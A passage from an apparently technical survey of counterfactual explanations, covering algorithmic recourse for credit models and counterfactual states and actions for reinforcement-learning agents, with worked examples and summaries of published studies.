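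Ustun and colleagues used the proof to audit models fitted to data on 30,000 credit card customers. They varied a training setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but under the strictest settings some people had no recourse. Among those who had recourse, the median person's required change in at least one feature rose from 20 percentiles to 39. Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, and they suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults. The lender could similarly count late payments for only two years. The applicant could then reach 40 + 20 = 60 without a raise by staying in the job for two years. In such cases, changing the model may be fairer than asking more of the applicant.

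The method's suggestions depend on the limits the programmer sets. In a test on another credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues let every feature change except age and number of dependants. The suggestions for a 28-year-old included lowering a count of past late payments from one to zero and raising a count of longer delays from zero to one. The first is impossible, at least until old payments drop off the record, and the second is bad advice because it would mean paying late.

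### Effects on other features

Even permitted changes can mislead if the program treats the features as independent. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) instead use a causal model to look for the intervention that requires the least effort. The model is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others and on unobserved factors.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance is at least $225,000. A customer with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If salary alone changes, the customer needs $25,000 more. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the balance. A three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl shows what a raise of only $10,000 would do:

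1. Abduction works out the unobserved factors from the facts. Here u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Action sets the chosen feature to its new value, a salary of $85,000.
3. Prediction recalculates whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the bank's total is 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000.

The bank approves, so the counterfactual asked for $15,000 too much.

The change described in a counterfactual can also be too small. If the lender's applicant changes employer and so loses their two years in the job, 20 thousand more is not enough. They would need to start on 70 thousand, or start on 60 thousand and wait a year for a raise of 5 thousand, since 65 + 5 − 10 = 60. Karimi and colleagues mention a farming team whose model recommends moving a rice paddy uphill. If every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about 1°C, the move may not improve the predicted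 yield.

"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that changing only the features named in a counterfactual generally produces that exact counterfactual only if those features affect no others. The paper also separates features that a person can change directly from those that change only when something else does. People can't directly set their own credit scores, for example, but their scores may rise when their savings do.

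For 50 people in a German credit dataset, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a formula for effort that Karimi and colleagues chose and on causal equations they fitted to the data, so they are weak evidence of how much effort real borrowers would save.

The main obstacle is getting the causal model. Observational data alone cannot determine it, as Karimi and colleagues note in their later survey. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only a diagram of which features affect which. It looks for actions that are likely to succeed, but it uses average effects, which are less accurate for any one person.

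### When the model changes

Advice can take years to follow, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 60 thousand, but the new rule takes off 12 points for a late payment instead of 10. The score is 58, and the lender refuses again. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues list three further kinds of robustness in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. A counterfactual may need to hold up when equally accurate models disagree, when the person slightly misses the target, or when the original input changes a little.

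Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for a change that would work even after the worst model update within a chosen range. Their method, ROAR, minimises

max over δ of loss(f_δ(x')) + λ d(x, x')

where f_δ is the model after an update δ, and the loss is high when that model would refuse x'. The program finds the update that does most damage to the current candidate, adjusts the candidate to withstand it, and repeats.

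Suppose the lender's future rule might add 4 to 6 points for each year in the job and subtract 8 to 12 for a late payment. In the worst case, the applicant needs an income of 64 thousand, since 64 + 8 − 12 = 60. If they wait instead of raising their income, they need six more years in the job rather than four, since 40 + 32 − 12 = 60. The uncertainty affects waiting more because the value of each extra year is also uncertain.

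Estimates of how large the changes must be to provide this protection vary widely. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's changes could be up to 30 times as large as those of its own method. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated ROAR's experiments, 36 of 72 measurements came within 15% of the published values, but measurements of the size of the changes often fell outside that range.

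Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared methods more directly by generating counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and testing each against 200 altered versions of the network. They used eight kinds of alteration, such as retraining on different data or changing the network's size. The table shows the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, and the average change per feature in median absolute deviations. RobX moves a counterfactual towards real cases where the model's output is stable, while APΔS guards against small shifts in the network's weights.

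| Method | Credit data: survived | Credit data: distance | Tumour data: survived | Tumour data: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| ROAR | 93% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
| RobX | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |

RobX was almost perfectly robust, but on the credit data it required about twice as much change as Wachter's method. ROAR required only slightly more change than Wachter's on these two datasets, but about three times as much on diabetes data. APΔS did well on the credit data, but on the tumour data only 11% of its counterfactuals survived when the network was retrained from a different random starting point. That kind of retraining changed nearly 5% of the networks' predictions, while small shifts in weights changed under 1%. Calling a counterfactual robust therefore means little unless one specifies which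 changes it can survive.

Advice can also lead to changes in the model if many people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a company that uses a model to choose software engineers to interview, and tells rejected applicants either to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better engineers, but software can fake daily activity on GitHub. If many applicants fake it, the activity stops indicating skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. Long service, which earns points from the lender, could stop predicting repayment in the same way if staying in a job does not make people more likely to repay. König and colleagues found that standard counterfactuals often failed after such retraining, whereas advice restricted to the causes of being qualified kept working across a wide range of settings.

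### The hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that providers cannot give people useful advice about what to change without making judgements on their behalf.

A recommended change to a feature doesn't always specify an action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing jobs, and each affects the other features differently. Causal recourse addresses this problem directly but incompletely. Karimi and colleagues did not cover single actions that change several features at once, such as finding a better-paid job, which they left for later work.

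Features also have no common scale for comparing how hard they are to change. Scaling them by their spread in a lender's data does not reflect how hard each change is for a particular applicant. Percentiles do not solve this, since Ustun and colleagues' default treats a one-percentile shift as equally hard in every feature. Modeling the difficulty for each person is more promising. After the pilot described in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, the same researchers studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios over two days and used the findings to build such a model. Its predictions of which counterfactual people preferred were 84.37% accurate.

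The provider must also guess what else matters to the person. Staying in a job for four years might secure the loan but mean turning down a post with better health insurance. "Approved" is also ambiguous, because a counterfactual that leads to a high-interest loan is no use to someone who would accept only a low rate. A lender could learn more by collecting data on people's health, families and plans, but this would invade the privacy that is part of their autonomy. Barocas and colleagues accept that giving up private information can be worthwhile, as when someone confides in a lawyer. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the client's interest.

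Lenders could ask people about their preferences, as *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) proposes, or show them several options. Barocas and colleagues argue that people may be unable to state every constraint that matters, and that showing enough options would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Another problem is that the lender may retrain the model before an applicant has made the recommended changes. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes those changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect someone who reaches the stated figures, but not someone who changes jobs to reach them and so loses their years in the old job.

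The argument is strong against presenting one computed change as the best advice for a particular person, but weaker against using counterfactuals as explanations, because the applicant's plans don't affect what the lender's rule would have done. Restricting counterfactuals to actionable changes can even make them worse explanations. Barocas and colleagues warn that it may hide how much a decision depended on something the person cannot change, such as race. The lender's applicant would hear about income and years in the job, but might never learn that one late payment had lowered their score by ten points.

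## Counterfactuals for a learned policy: alternative states

A program can treat the state of a driverless taxi like a loan application and look for the smallest change that would make the taxi brake. The first methods for finding counterfactuals for a policy did roughly this. But a policy makes decisions in sequence, so such a counterfactual is harder to interpret than one for the lender's rule.

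The taxi's state depends on what the taxi did a moment ago, whereas a loan application doesn't depend on the lender's decision about the previous one. The taxi may also be turning now because of something several streets ahead. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent (a program that follows a policy) that must pick up a key and take it to a lock of the same colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key earlier and is now heading for the blue lock, which a counterfactual about the squares around it would miss.

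Feature similarity is also a poor measure of how far apart two states are. Suppose the taxi would stop for a passenger if the taxi were on the other bank of a river, 50 metres away. The two positions have almost the same coordinates, but if the nearest bridge is far off, the taxi may need a hundred actions to cross. Chance matters too, because someone else may have picked up the passenger by the time the taxi arrives.

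### What an action is worth

Many policies rely on estimates called Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the average return an agent gets if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step gave the taxi a return of 8.1. Suppose it earns this reward by taking the main road to a passenger. A side street gets it there on the second step, for a return of 9, unless a level crossing is closed. If the crossing is closed, the taxi arrives on the sixth step, for a return of 5.9. If this happens half the time, the Q-value of the side street is (9 + 5.9) / 2 = 7.45. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore takes the main road.

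In a counterfactual state where the taxi can see that the crossing is open, the side street is worth 9 and the taxi takes it. This answer is correct, but it makes sense only to someone who knows the taxi's destination and knows that the taxi is penalized for delay.

### What can be varied

In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic list five kinds of cause that a counterfactual could change: the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an unexpected event, and the social or legal expectations placed on the agent. Changing one of these could change a single action, a plan or the whole policy. For instance, if a car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, the explanation might be that it would have slowed down if it had preferred safety to speed. Developers set such preferences through the reward, so this kind of counterfactual could help them find the right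 balance between objectives.

Another option is to change past actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) does this for tasks such as diabetes control, where an action is a quantity rather than a choice from a list.

A program can also change the policy itself. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its average return J to a chosen target. It minimises

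|J − target| + k × D(π₀, π)

where D measures how much the action probabilities of the new policy π differ from those of the original π₀, and k sets how much that difference counts. *BXRL* (2026) extends the idea from returns to any behaviour that someone can measure, such as collisions. The answer might be that a car would collide less if it slowed down more often when another vehicle was close ahead, with its other habits unchanged. The search can end at any of several equally small changes, depending on where it starts.

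*TalkToAgent* (2025) supports what-if queries, in which the person picks the change. They can ask what would happen if the agent held a different action for some time, behaved in a style they describe in words, or followed a different policy.

Counterfactual states most closely resemble the explanations given for loan decisions, but few methods produce them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five such methods among 54 works on explaining an agent's actions.

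### Redrawing the screen

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) worked with agents that play old Atari video games. In these games the state is the picture on the screen, so a counterfactual state is another picture. Changing pixels directly doesn't work well. When the researchers tried an existing method that does this, it either left the screen unchanged or covered it in specks like snow.

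Their own method uses the structure of the agent's neural network. The network first reduces the screen to 256 numbers, then uses them to compute a probability for each action. The 256 numbers are a compressed description of the situation that contains what the network needs to choose an action, and they define a point in a latent space.

The researchers train several more networks around this one. An encoder compresses the screen to 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Without a discriminator, the generator would ignore the probabilities, because the 16 numbers can carry everything it needs. The discriminator is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The encoder therefore learns to leave out information about the choice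 of action, and the generator has to get it from the probabilities. An earlier system used the same method to encode a picture of a flower without its colour, so that it could redraw the flower in another colour.

To make a counterfactual, the program keeps the 16 numbers and changes the probabilities. It can't just set the probability of "move right" to 1, since the agent may never produce such probabilities and the picture could look wrong. Instead it moves through latent space. Another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, re-encodes the 256 numbers as 128 in a space with fewer gaps, which are regions that match no real situation. Starting from the actual state's point z₀, the program looks for the point z that minimises

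‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a'))

where π(z, a') is the probability of the wanted action a' at z. The first term keeps z close to the actual state, and the second falls as the wanted action becomes more likely. The generator then draws a screen from the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities at z.

Some of the pictures are easy to interpret. In Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of each cube it lands on. One counterfactual state shows that the character would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube up and to the right. Other pictures show impossible states. One from a submarine game contains two submarines, although the generator's training images never contained more than one.

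Thirty people rated Space Invaders screens on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Olson and colleagues report that the difference between real screens and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a full point, this is weak evidence that people couldn't tell them apart.

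### Spotting a faulty agent

Their main experiment tested whether counterfactual states could help people find a fault. In Space Invaders, the player's ship shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers. The researchers trained one agent normally and another with the part of the screen containing its ship blanked out. The two agents scored about equally well.

Sixty non-experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent, at moments picked by a formula, and guessed again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactual states, and the other half saw the nearest real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

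With generated states, the number who were right rose from 17 of 30 to 27. Nobody in this group had identified the exact fault from the videos, but 60% did after the explanations. With real frames, the number fell from 19 of 30 to 14, a change that was not statistically significant.

The second group makes it unlikely that people improved simply because they had another try. It doesn't show that generated pictures are always better than real ones, partly because the researchers used different rules to choose the contrast action for each group. But even the nearest of 25 million real frames could come from a restarted game or show many more aliens. Some real frames also hid the fault by showing the ship in a new position, whereas the ship never moved in the generated states for the faulty agent.

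People could therefore find the fault by noticing which object never changed. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) argue in *GANterfactual-RL* that explanations should also help with harder tasks, such as working out an agent's strategy. That requires showing how objects would have to change, as well as which ones.

### Translating between actions

Huber and colleagues adapted a technique that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras without changing the background. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, groups states by the action the agent takes in them. To explain why Pacman went left and not right, the program translates the actual screen from the "left" group into the "right" group.

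A generator receives the screen and the wanted action and draws a new screen. Its training has three aims. The new screen should look real to a discriminator, and the discriminator should also classify it as one where the agent takes the wanted action. The third aim is to change nothing unnecessary, which the program enforces by translating the screen back again and penalising

‖s − G(G(s, a'), a)‖₁

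This is the total difference between the original screen s and the screen produced by translating s to action a' and back to a. The method needs only examples of screens and the actions taken on them, whereas Olson's requires access to the agent's network.

The examples need preparation because a trained agent revisits the same states and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time to reach more varied states, but left the random actions out of the examples. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of examples for each action. Without this preparation, validity for one agent fell from 59% to 45%.

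Across five agents playing Pacman and Space Invaders, the new method produced the wanted action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson's. Random guessing among the agents' five or six actions would do worse. Even so, at least 30% of the new method's pictures were not valid counterfactuals, because the agent would not have taken the action given in the caption.

Three of the five agents played Pacman, each trained with a different reward. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for each step it survived. In a user study, participants saw five states for each Pacman agent and had to pick the object that mattered most to its play. Out of three points, they averaged 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL's. The GANterfactual-RL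 group did significantly better than both other groups.

The study's exclusion rules may have exaggerated this gain. Each group began with 30 people, but the final analysis included all 30 of those given no counterfactuals, 28 of those given Olson's and 23 of those given GANterfactual-RL's. Some participants were excluded for never looking at a counterfactual, a rule that could not apply to the group without any. Careless participants were therefore more likely to be removed from the groups with explanations.

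Understanding an agent better also didn't help people decide which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that surviving longer brings more points, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. The counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either. Those who saw Olson's were significantly less satisfied (3.20 out of 5) than those who saw none (3.77), and some participants in both groups with counterfactuals complained about visual errors.

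### When a valid picture explains nothing

Atari agents usually take the last four frames as input, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. GANterfactual-RL generates one frame and gives the agent four copies of it, so nothing appears to move. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames. It also computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the agent, and penalises changes to other pixels.

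Samadi and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated driving and on Atari games. On a motorway, their method produced the wanted action in at least 99% of cases, compared with 74% to 78% for GANterfactual-RL, which sometimes put vehicles off the road. In one example, a car is speeding up. The method makes it slow down by surrounding it with other vehicles, and makes it move left by blocking the lanes ahead and to the right. The researchers take such changes as a sign that the policy is sensible. They did not test the explanations on people.

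Their results also show that validity can be misleading. On Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, SAFE-RL's validity was 39% to 57%, while Olson's method reached 71% to 100%, far above what Huber and colleagues had measured for it on the same games. Samadi and colleagues found that Olson's method had overfitted and was drawing repeated scenes. A generator that always draws the same screen, one on which the agent moves left, is perfectly valid for every question about moving left, even though its output is unrelated to the state that needs explaining.

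*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar failure. In one counterfactual state for the game Ms Pacman, the agent moves left even though Ms Pacman isn't on the screen.

Validity also needs a different definition when actions are continuous, because almost any change in the traffic will alter a car's steering angle slightly. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) therefore counts a counterfactual state as valid only if the action changes by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of five degrees, a state that makes the car steer three degrees further left would not count. Too low a threshold produces trivial explanations, but raising it too far rules out small corrections that may matter.

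### What the agent expected to see

A more recent method is meant for people who can't retrain an agent but can change its environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) start with agents that learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They train a second model on the same experience in reverse order to predict the previous state.

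Suppose a household robot walks past the stove when its owner wanted it to stop there. The world model predicts the state that stopping would have led to. The reverse model then predicts the state that would normally come before that one. The owner sees a picture of how the kitchen should have looked for the robot to stop, and might notice that something is in the way.

In an online experiment with 70 people, a simulated robot failed to make coffee in four scenarios because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw pictures of what the robot had expected at the moment of each snapshot. To explain a failure, people chose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right. Those with the extra pictures were right 64.86% of the time, compared with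 26.52% for the others, and took no longer.

This is a large effect, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted the agents to kitchens where nothing ever moved, so the reverse model was trained only on kitchens in their original condition. Its pictures showed roughly what had been there before the researchers changed the kitchen, and people could compare them with the altered version. If an agent had been trained in varied surroundings, there would be no single expected kitchen to show. The reverse model also learns which states usually come before a given result, so the policy might not choose the wanted action in the state it generates.

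### Searching possible futures

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search only among states the agent can reach from the current one, whereas the methods described so far generate a state without checking whether the agent could reach it. They test the method on a five-by-five grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls can block the shot. The agent can chop them down, but they may grow back or be rebuilt by chance.

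If someone asks why the agent didn't shoot, RACCER looks for a short, likely and reliable path of actions A to a state where it would. For a current state x and a wanted action a', it minimises

L(x, A, a') = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a')

R, called reachability, is the number of actions in the path, scaled to between 0 and 1. F, called fidelity, is 1 minus the probability that the policy would choose all of those actions. The program computes these probabilities by applying a softmax function to the Q-values, so actions with higher Q-values get higher probabilities. For example, the taxi's Q-values of 8.1 and 7.45 become probabilities of 66% and 34%. S, called stochastic certainty, is 1 minus the probability that the policy chooses the wanted action at the end of the path. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

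Suppose the agent can clear its line of fire by chopping down one tree, which the policy would do with probability 0.5. The tree grows back at once in two of ten simulations. If RACCER divides path lengths by a maximum of 20 and weights the three parts equally, the loss is 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.75. The agent can also walk around the tree in three moves, each with probability 0.9, and will then always have a clear shot. The probability of all three moves is 0.73, so the loss is 0.15 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.42. RACCER selects the longer path because the policy is more likely to take it and it is more reliable.

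The printed formulas for S contradict each other. The definition subtracts the probability of success from 1, so lower values are better. The formula for estimating S from simulations omits this subtraction and gives the share of simulations that succeed, so higher values are better. With the estimation formula, S in the example would be 0.8 for chopping and 1 for walking. The losses would be 1.35 and 1.42, so the program would choose chopping, the less reliable path. The published results treat low values as better, which agrees with the definition. The weights are also printed as −1, but minimising this loss requires positive weights.

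To find good paths, the program builds a tree with the current state at its root and a branch for each possible action. In each round, it follows the most promising branches, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds the states that come next and simulates each path several times. After 300 rounds, it returns the best state in which the policy would take the wanted action.

The result describes what could happen next to make the agent shoot, whereas ordinary counterfactuals, such as those from Olson's and Huber's methods, show how the present would have had to differ. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore call their explanations prefactual.

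In the dragon game, GANterfactual-RL returned a counterfactual state for every question, but only 76% of these states were possible under the rules and 58% were valid. RACCER found a state for only 75.4% of the 500 questions, but all of its states were possible and valid. In 80 of its 123 failures, no counterfactual existed because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. Users can't learn this from a method that always returns an answer. RACCER also scored far better on reachability, but mainly because the researchers gave GANterfactual-RL the worst possible score whenever its state didn't appear in the search tree.

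Gajcin and Dusparic then compared RACCER's explanations with GANterfactual-RL's in a study with 121 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks. For each of two agents, people studied ten states with two counterfactuals each, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and complete.

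The RACCER group was no better than the GANterfactual-RL group at choosing between the agents. One agent avoided costly actions and the other finished as fast as it could, and people had to say which they would use to save money or time. The RACCER group was right in 53.17% of cases and the GANterfactual-RL group in 58.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant. This agrees with Huber and colleagues' finding that understanding an agent's behaviour better need not help people choose the right agent. The study had no group without explanations, so the prediction results show that RACCER's explanations were better than GANterfactual-RL's, but not how much either helped.

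### Speed against plausibility

Most of these tests used games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that collects several methods, and tests it on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. An agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. Each action moves up to ten bikes from one station to another.

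The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with tables of numbers instead of pictures and compared it with three versions of RACCER. One uses the original tree search. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary search to find future actions, and RACCER-Rewind uses one to change past actions. The researchers asked for explanations of the 100 states where the agent's decision mattered most.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible | Features changed |
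|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 16 hours | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. The search methods produce only plausible states because they return states that the simulator reaches. GANterfactual-RL has no such guarantee and may, for example, put more bikes at a station than it can hold. Gajcin and colleagues could easily filter out such states here by writing down the rules, but nobody has a complete list of what is impossible in traffic or medicine. However, the search methods need a simulator that they can reset to any state, which is also hard to build for those fields.

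Training time matters less to someone who wants many explanations. In 16 hours, a computer could run about 300 tree searches or 1,650 searches with RACCER-Advance. For more searches than that, GANterfactual-RL is faster overall, at least until the policy changes and the generator needs retraining. An operator who wants to question a surprising transfer as it happens may not be able to wait even 35 seconds, but an engineer checking a policy before deployment can leave a search running overnight.

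None of the methods gave sparse explanations. Even the tree search changed 31% of the features, or about 12 of the 38, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Staying within the simulation partly explains this, because time passes and demand shifts at every station while the agent acts. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action as a contrast, so a state in which the agent would move eight bikes instead of seven counted as a success. Few people would ask why it hadn't moved one more. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

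## Counterfactuals for a learned policy: alternative actions

After a self-driving car crashes, people usually want to know what it should have done, and a counterfactual state may not tell them. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that hits another vehicle but would have avoided the crash if it had been one lane further left or right. The left lane was already occupied, so the car could only have moved right. Both counterfactual states are valid, and you have to look at what happened before the crash to tell which one the car could have reached. A counterfactual action sequence avoids this problem because it starts from a real earlier moment and changes only what the agent did.

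To work out what would have followed from a different action, researchers also have to decide what to assume about chance, because the same journey can turn out differently on another day. A loan model doesn't raise this difficulty, since it gives the same application the same score every time.

### Replaying and simulating afresh

A program can replay an episode with the same chance events, or it can simulate the episode again from the same starting point with newly drawn ones. The two methods can lead to opposite recommendations.

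In the earlier example, the taxi took the main road, for a return of 8.1, because the side street averaged only 7.45. The side street had a level crossing that was closed half the time. Suppose the railway's records later show that the crossing was open. A replay keeps it open and gives the side street a return of 9, so the taxi would have done better to go that way. A fresh simulation closes the crossing half the time and gives an average of 7.45, so the main road was the better choice.

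Both answers are correct. The replay shows how this journey could have gone better, while the fresh simulation shows how good the decision was given the information available to the taxi at the time. An engineer who saw only the replay might change the policy to prefer the side street, which would make the taxi perform worse on average.

With a simulator, replaying is simple, because the program can store the random numbers from the original run and use them again. Dong and colleagues simulate afresh instead. Their method looks for insulin doses that would have given a diabetes patient better glucose control, and it measures the size of the change as

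Σ |aᵢ − a'ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where aᵢ is the actual dose at step i, a'ᵢ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose by 0.01 units therefore counts for more if the dose was small. Users can also require certain actions to follow a fixed rule, such as a doctor's instruction to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In one illustration, an hour of treatment had a total reward of 12.8, and a changed sequence that obeyed this rule had 13.7. But Dong and colleagues simulate several alternatives for each recorded episode and count a success if any of them beats the original. Some of those successes may reflect better luck rather than better doses.

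### When nobody can rewind

Doctors can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a substitute. It starts with a model, fitted to past records, that gives the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities are enough to simulate a new course of illness, but they don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient with a different treatment.

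To adapt their example, suppose a patient can end up in one of four states. The probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under treatment A, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under treatment B. The patient received A and ended up in state 2. We can picture chance as a random number between 0 and 1, where each state occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability, and the stretches can be in any order. The table shows two possible orders for treatment B.

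| State | Treatment A | Treatment B, order 1-2-3-4 | Treatment B, order 1-2-4-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The patient ended up in state 2 after treatment A, so the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5 under either order. With the same number, treatment B would have led to state 3 under one order and state 4 under the other. Both orders reproduce all the probabilities exactly, so no amount of data can show which is right.

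State 3 is also a strange answer, because treatment B makes it less likely than A does and leaves state 2 equally likely. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The result can switch from state i to state j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Treatment B multiplies the probability of state 4 by 2.5, that of state 2 by 1 and that of state 3 by 0.83, so only state 4 could have replaced state 2.

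Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It is a structural causal model, like the equations for salary and balance in the recourse example, with random noise as the unobserved factor. For every possible next state j, the model adds up

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the state's probability and gⱼ is noise from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest total is the one that occurs. With Gumbel noise, each state wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

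Suppose the noise for the four states was 0, 1, 0.2 and 0.6. Under treatment A, the totals are −1.39, −0.39, −1.00 and −1.01, so state 2 occurs because it has the highest total. Under treatment B with the same noise, state 2's total is still −0.39, but state 4's rises to −0.09, so state 4 occurs instead.

The actual noise is unknown, so the program draws many sets of noise, keeps those that would have produced the observed result, and applies the new probabilities to each. In this example, the patient would have stayed in state 2 with a probability of 77% and ended up in state 4 with a probability of 23%. Simulating treatment B from scratch gives 25% for state 2, 25% for state 3 and 50% for state 4.

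Oberst and Sontag tried the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a policy on these patients' records. The policy appeared better than the treatment the patients had received, both by standard estimates and by the average of the counterfactuals, but it was worse. The individual counterfactuals helped to show why. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would have saved them. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The researchers had deliberately left glucose and diabetes out of the records, so the policy could not take them into account. The counterfactual was wrong, but it was specific enough for a doctor to check against the patient's chart.

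### How much depends on the noise

The Gumbel-max model is only one of many that fit the same probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a small case where it gives an odd answer. One state could have come next in the actual episode but didn't, yet the model raises that state's probability from 0.6 to 0.65 in the counterfactual, as though its failure to occur were evidence for it.

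Lally and colleagues add a condition that excludes this. They then calculate the lowest and highest probabilities across the remaining models instead of choosing one model. In the four-state example, their formulas give the patient a 50% to 100% chance of staying in state 2, so the Gumbel-max figure of 77% is much less certain than it looks.

They also choose the alternative actions with the best worst-case return within these limits. In a grid world with a lot of randomness, the average worst-case return was −81, compared with −230 for actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model. Part of the difference arises because their method keeps the actual actions when it can't guarantee an improvement. When someone reviews a patient's death, sometimes the only defensible answer is that the records aren't enough to show that another treatment would have helped, though this may disappoint the reviewer.

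### Changing at most k actions

A search for better actions might change every action in an episode, which would not help anyone see where the episode went wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) therefore allow at most k actions to change, and look for the changes that would have given the highest average total reward. They use the Gumbel-max model to keep chance fixed.

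Their program works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average total that is still possible from state s with r steps and c changes left. It is the larger of these two quantities:

keep: R(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) h(s', r − 1, c)

change: max over b ≠ a of [R(s, b) + Σ P(s' | s, b) h(s', r − 1, c − 1)]

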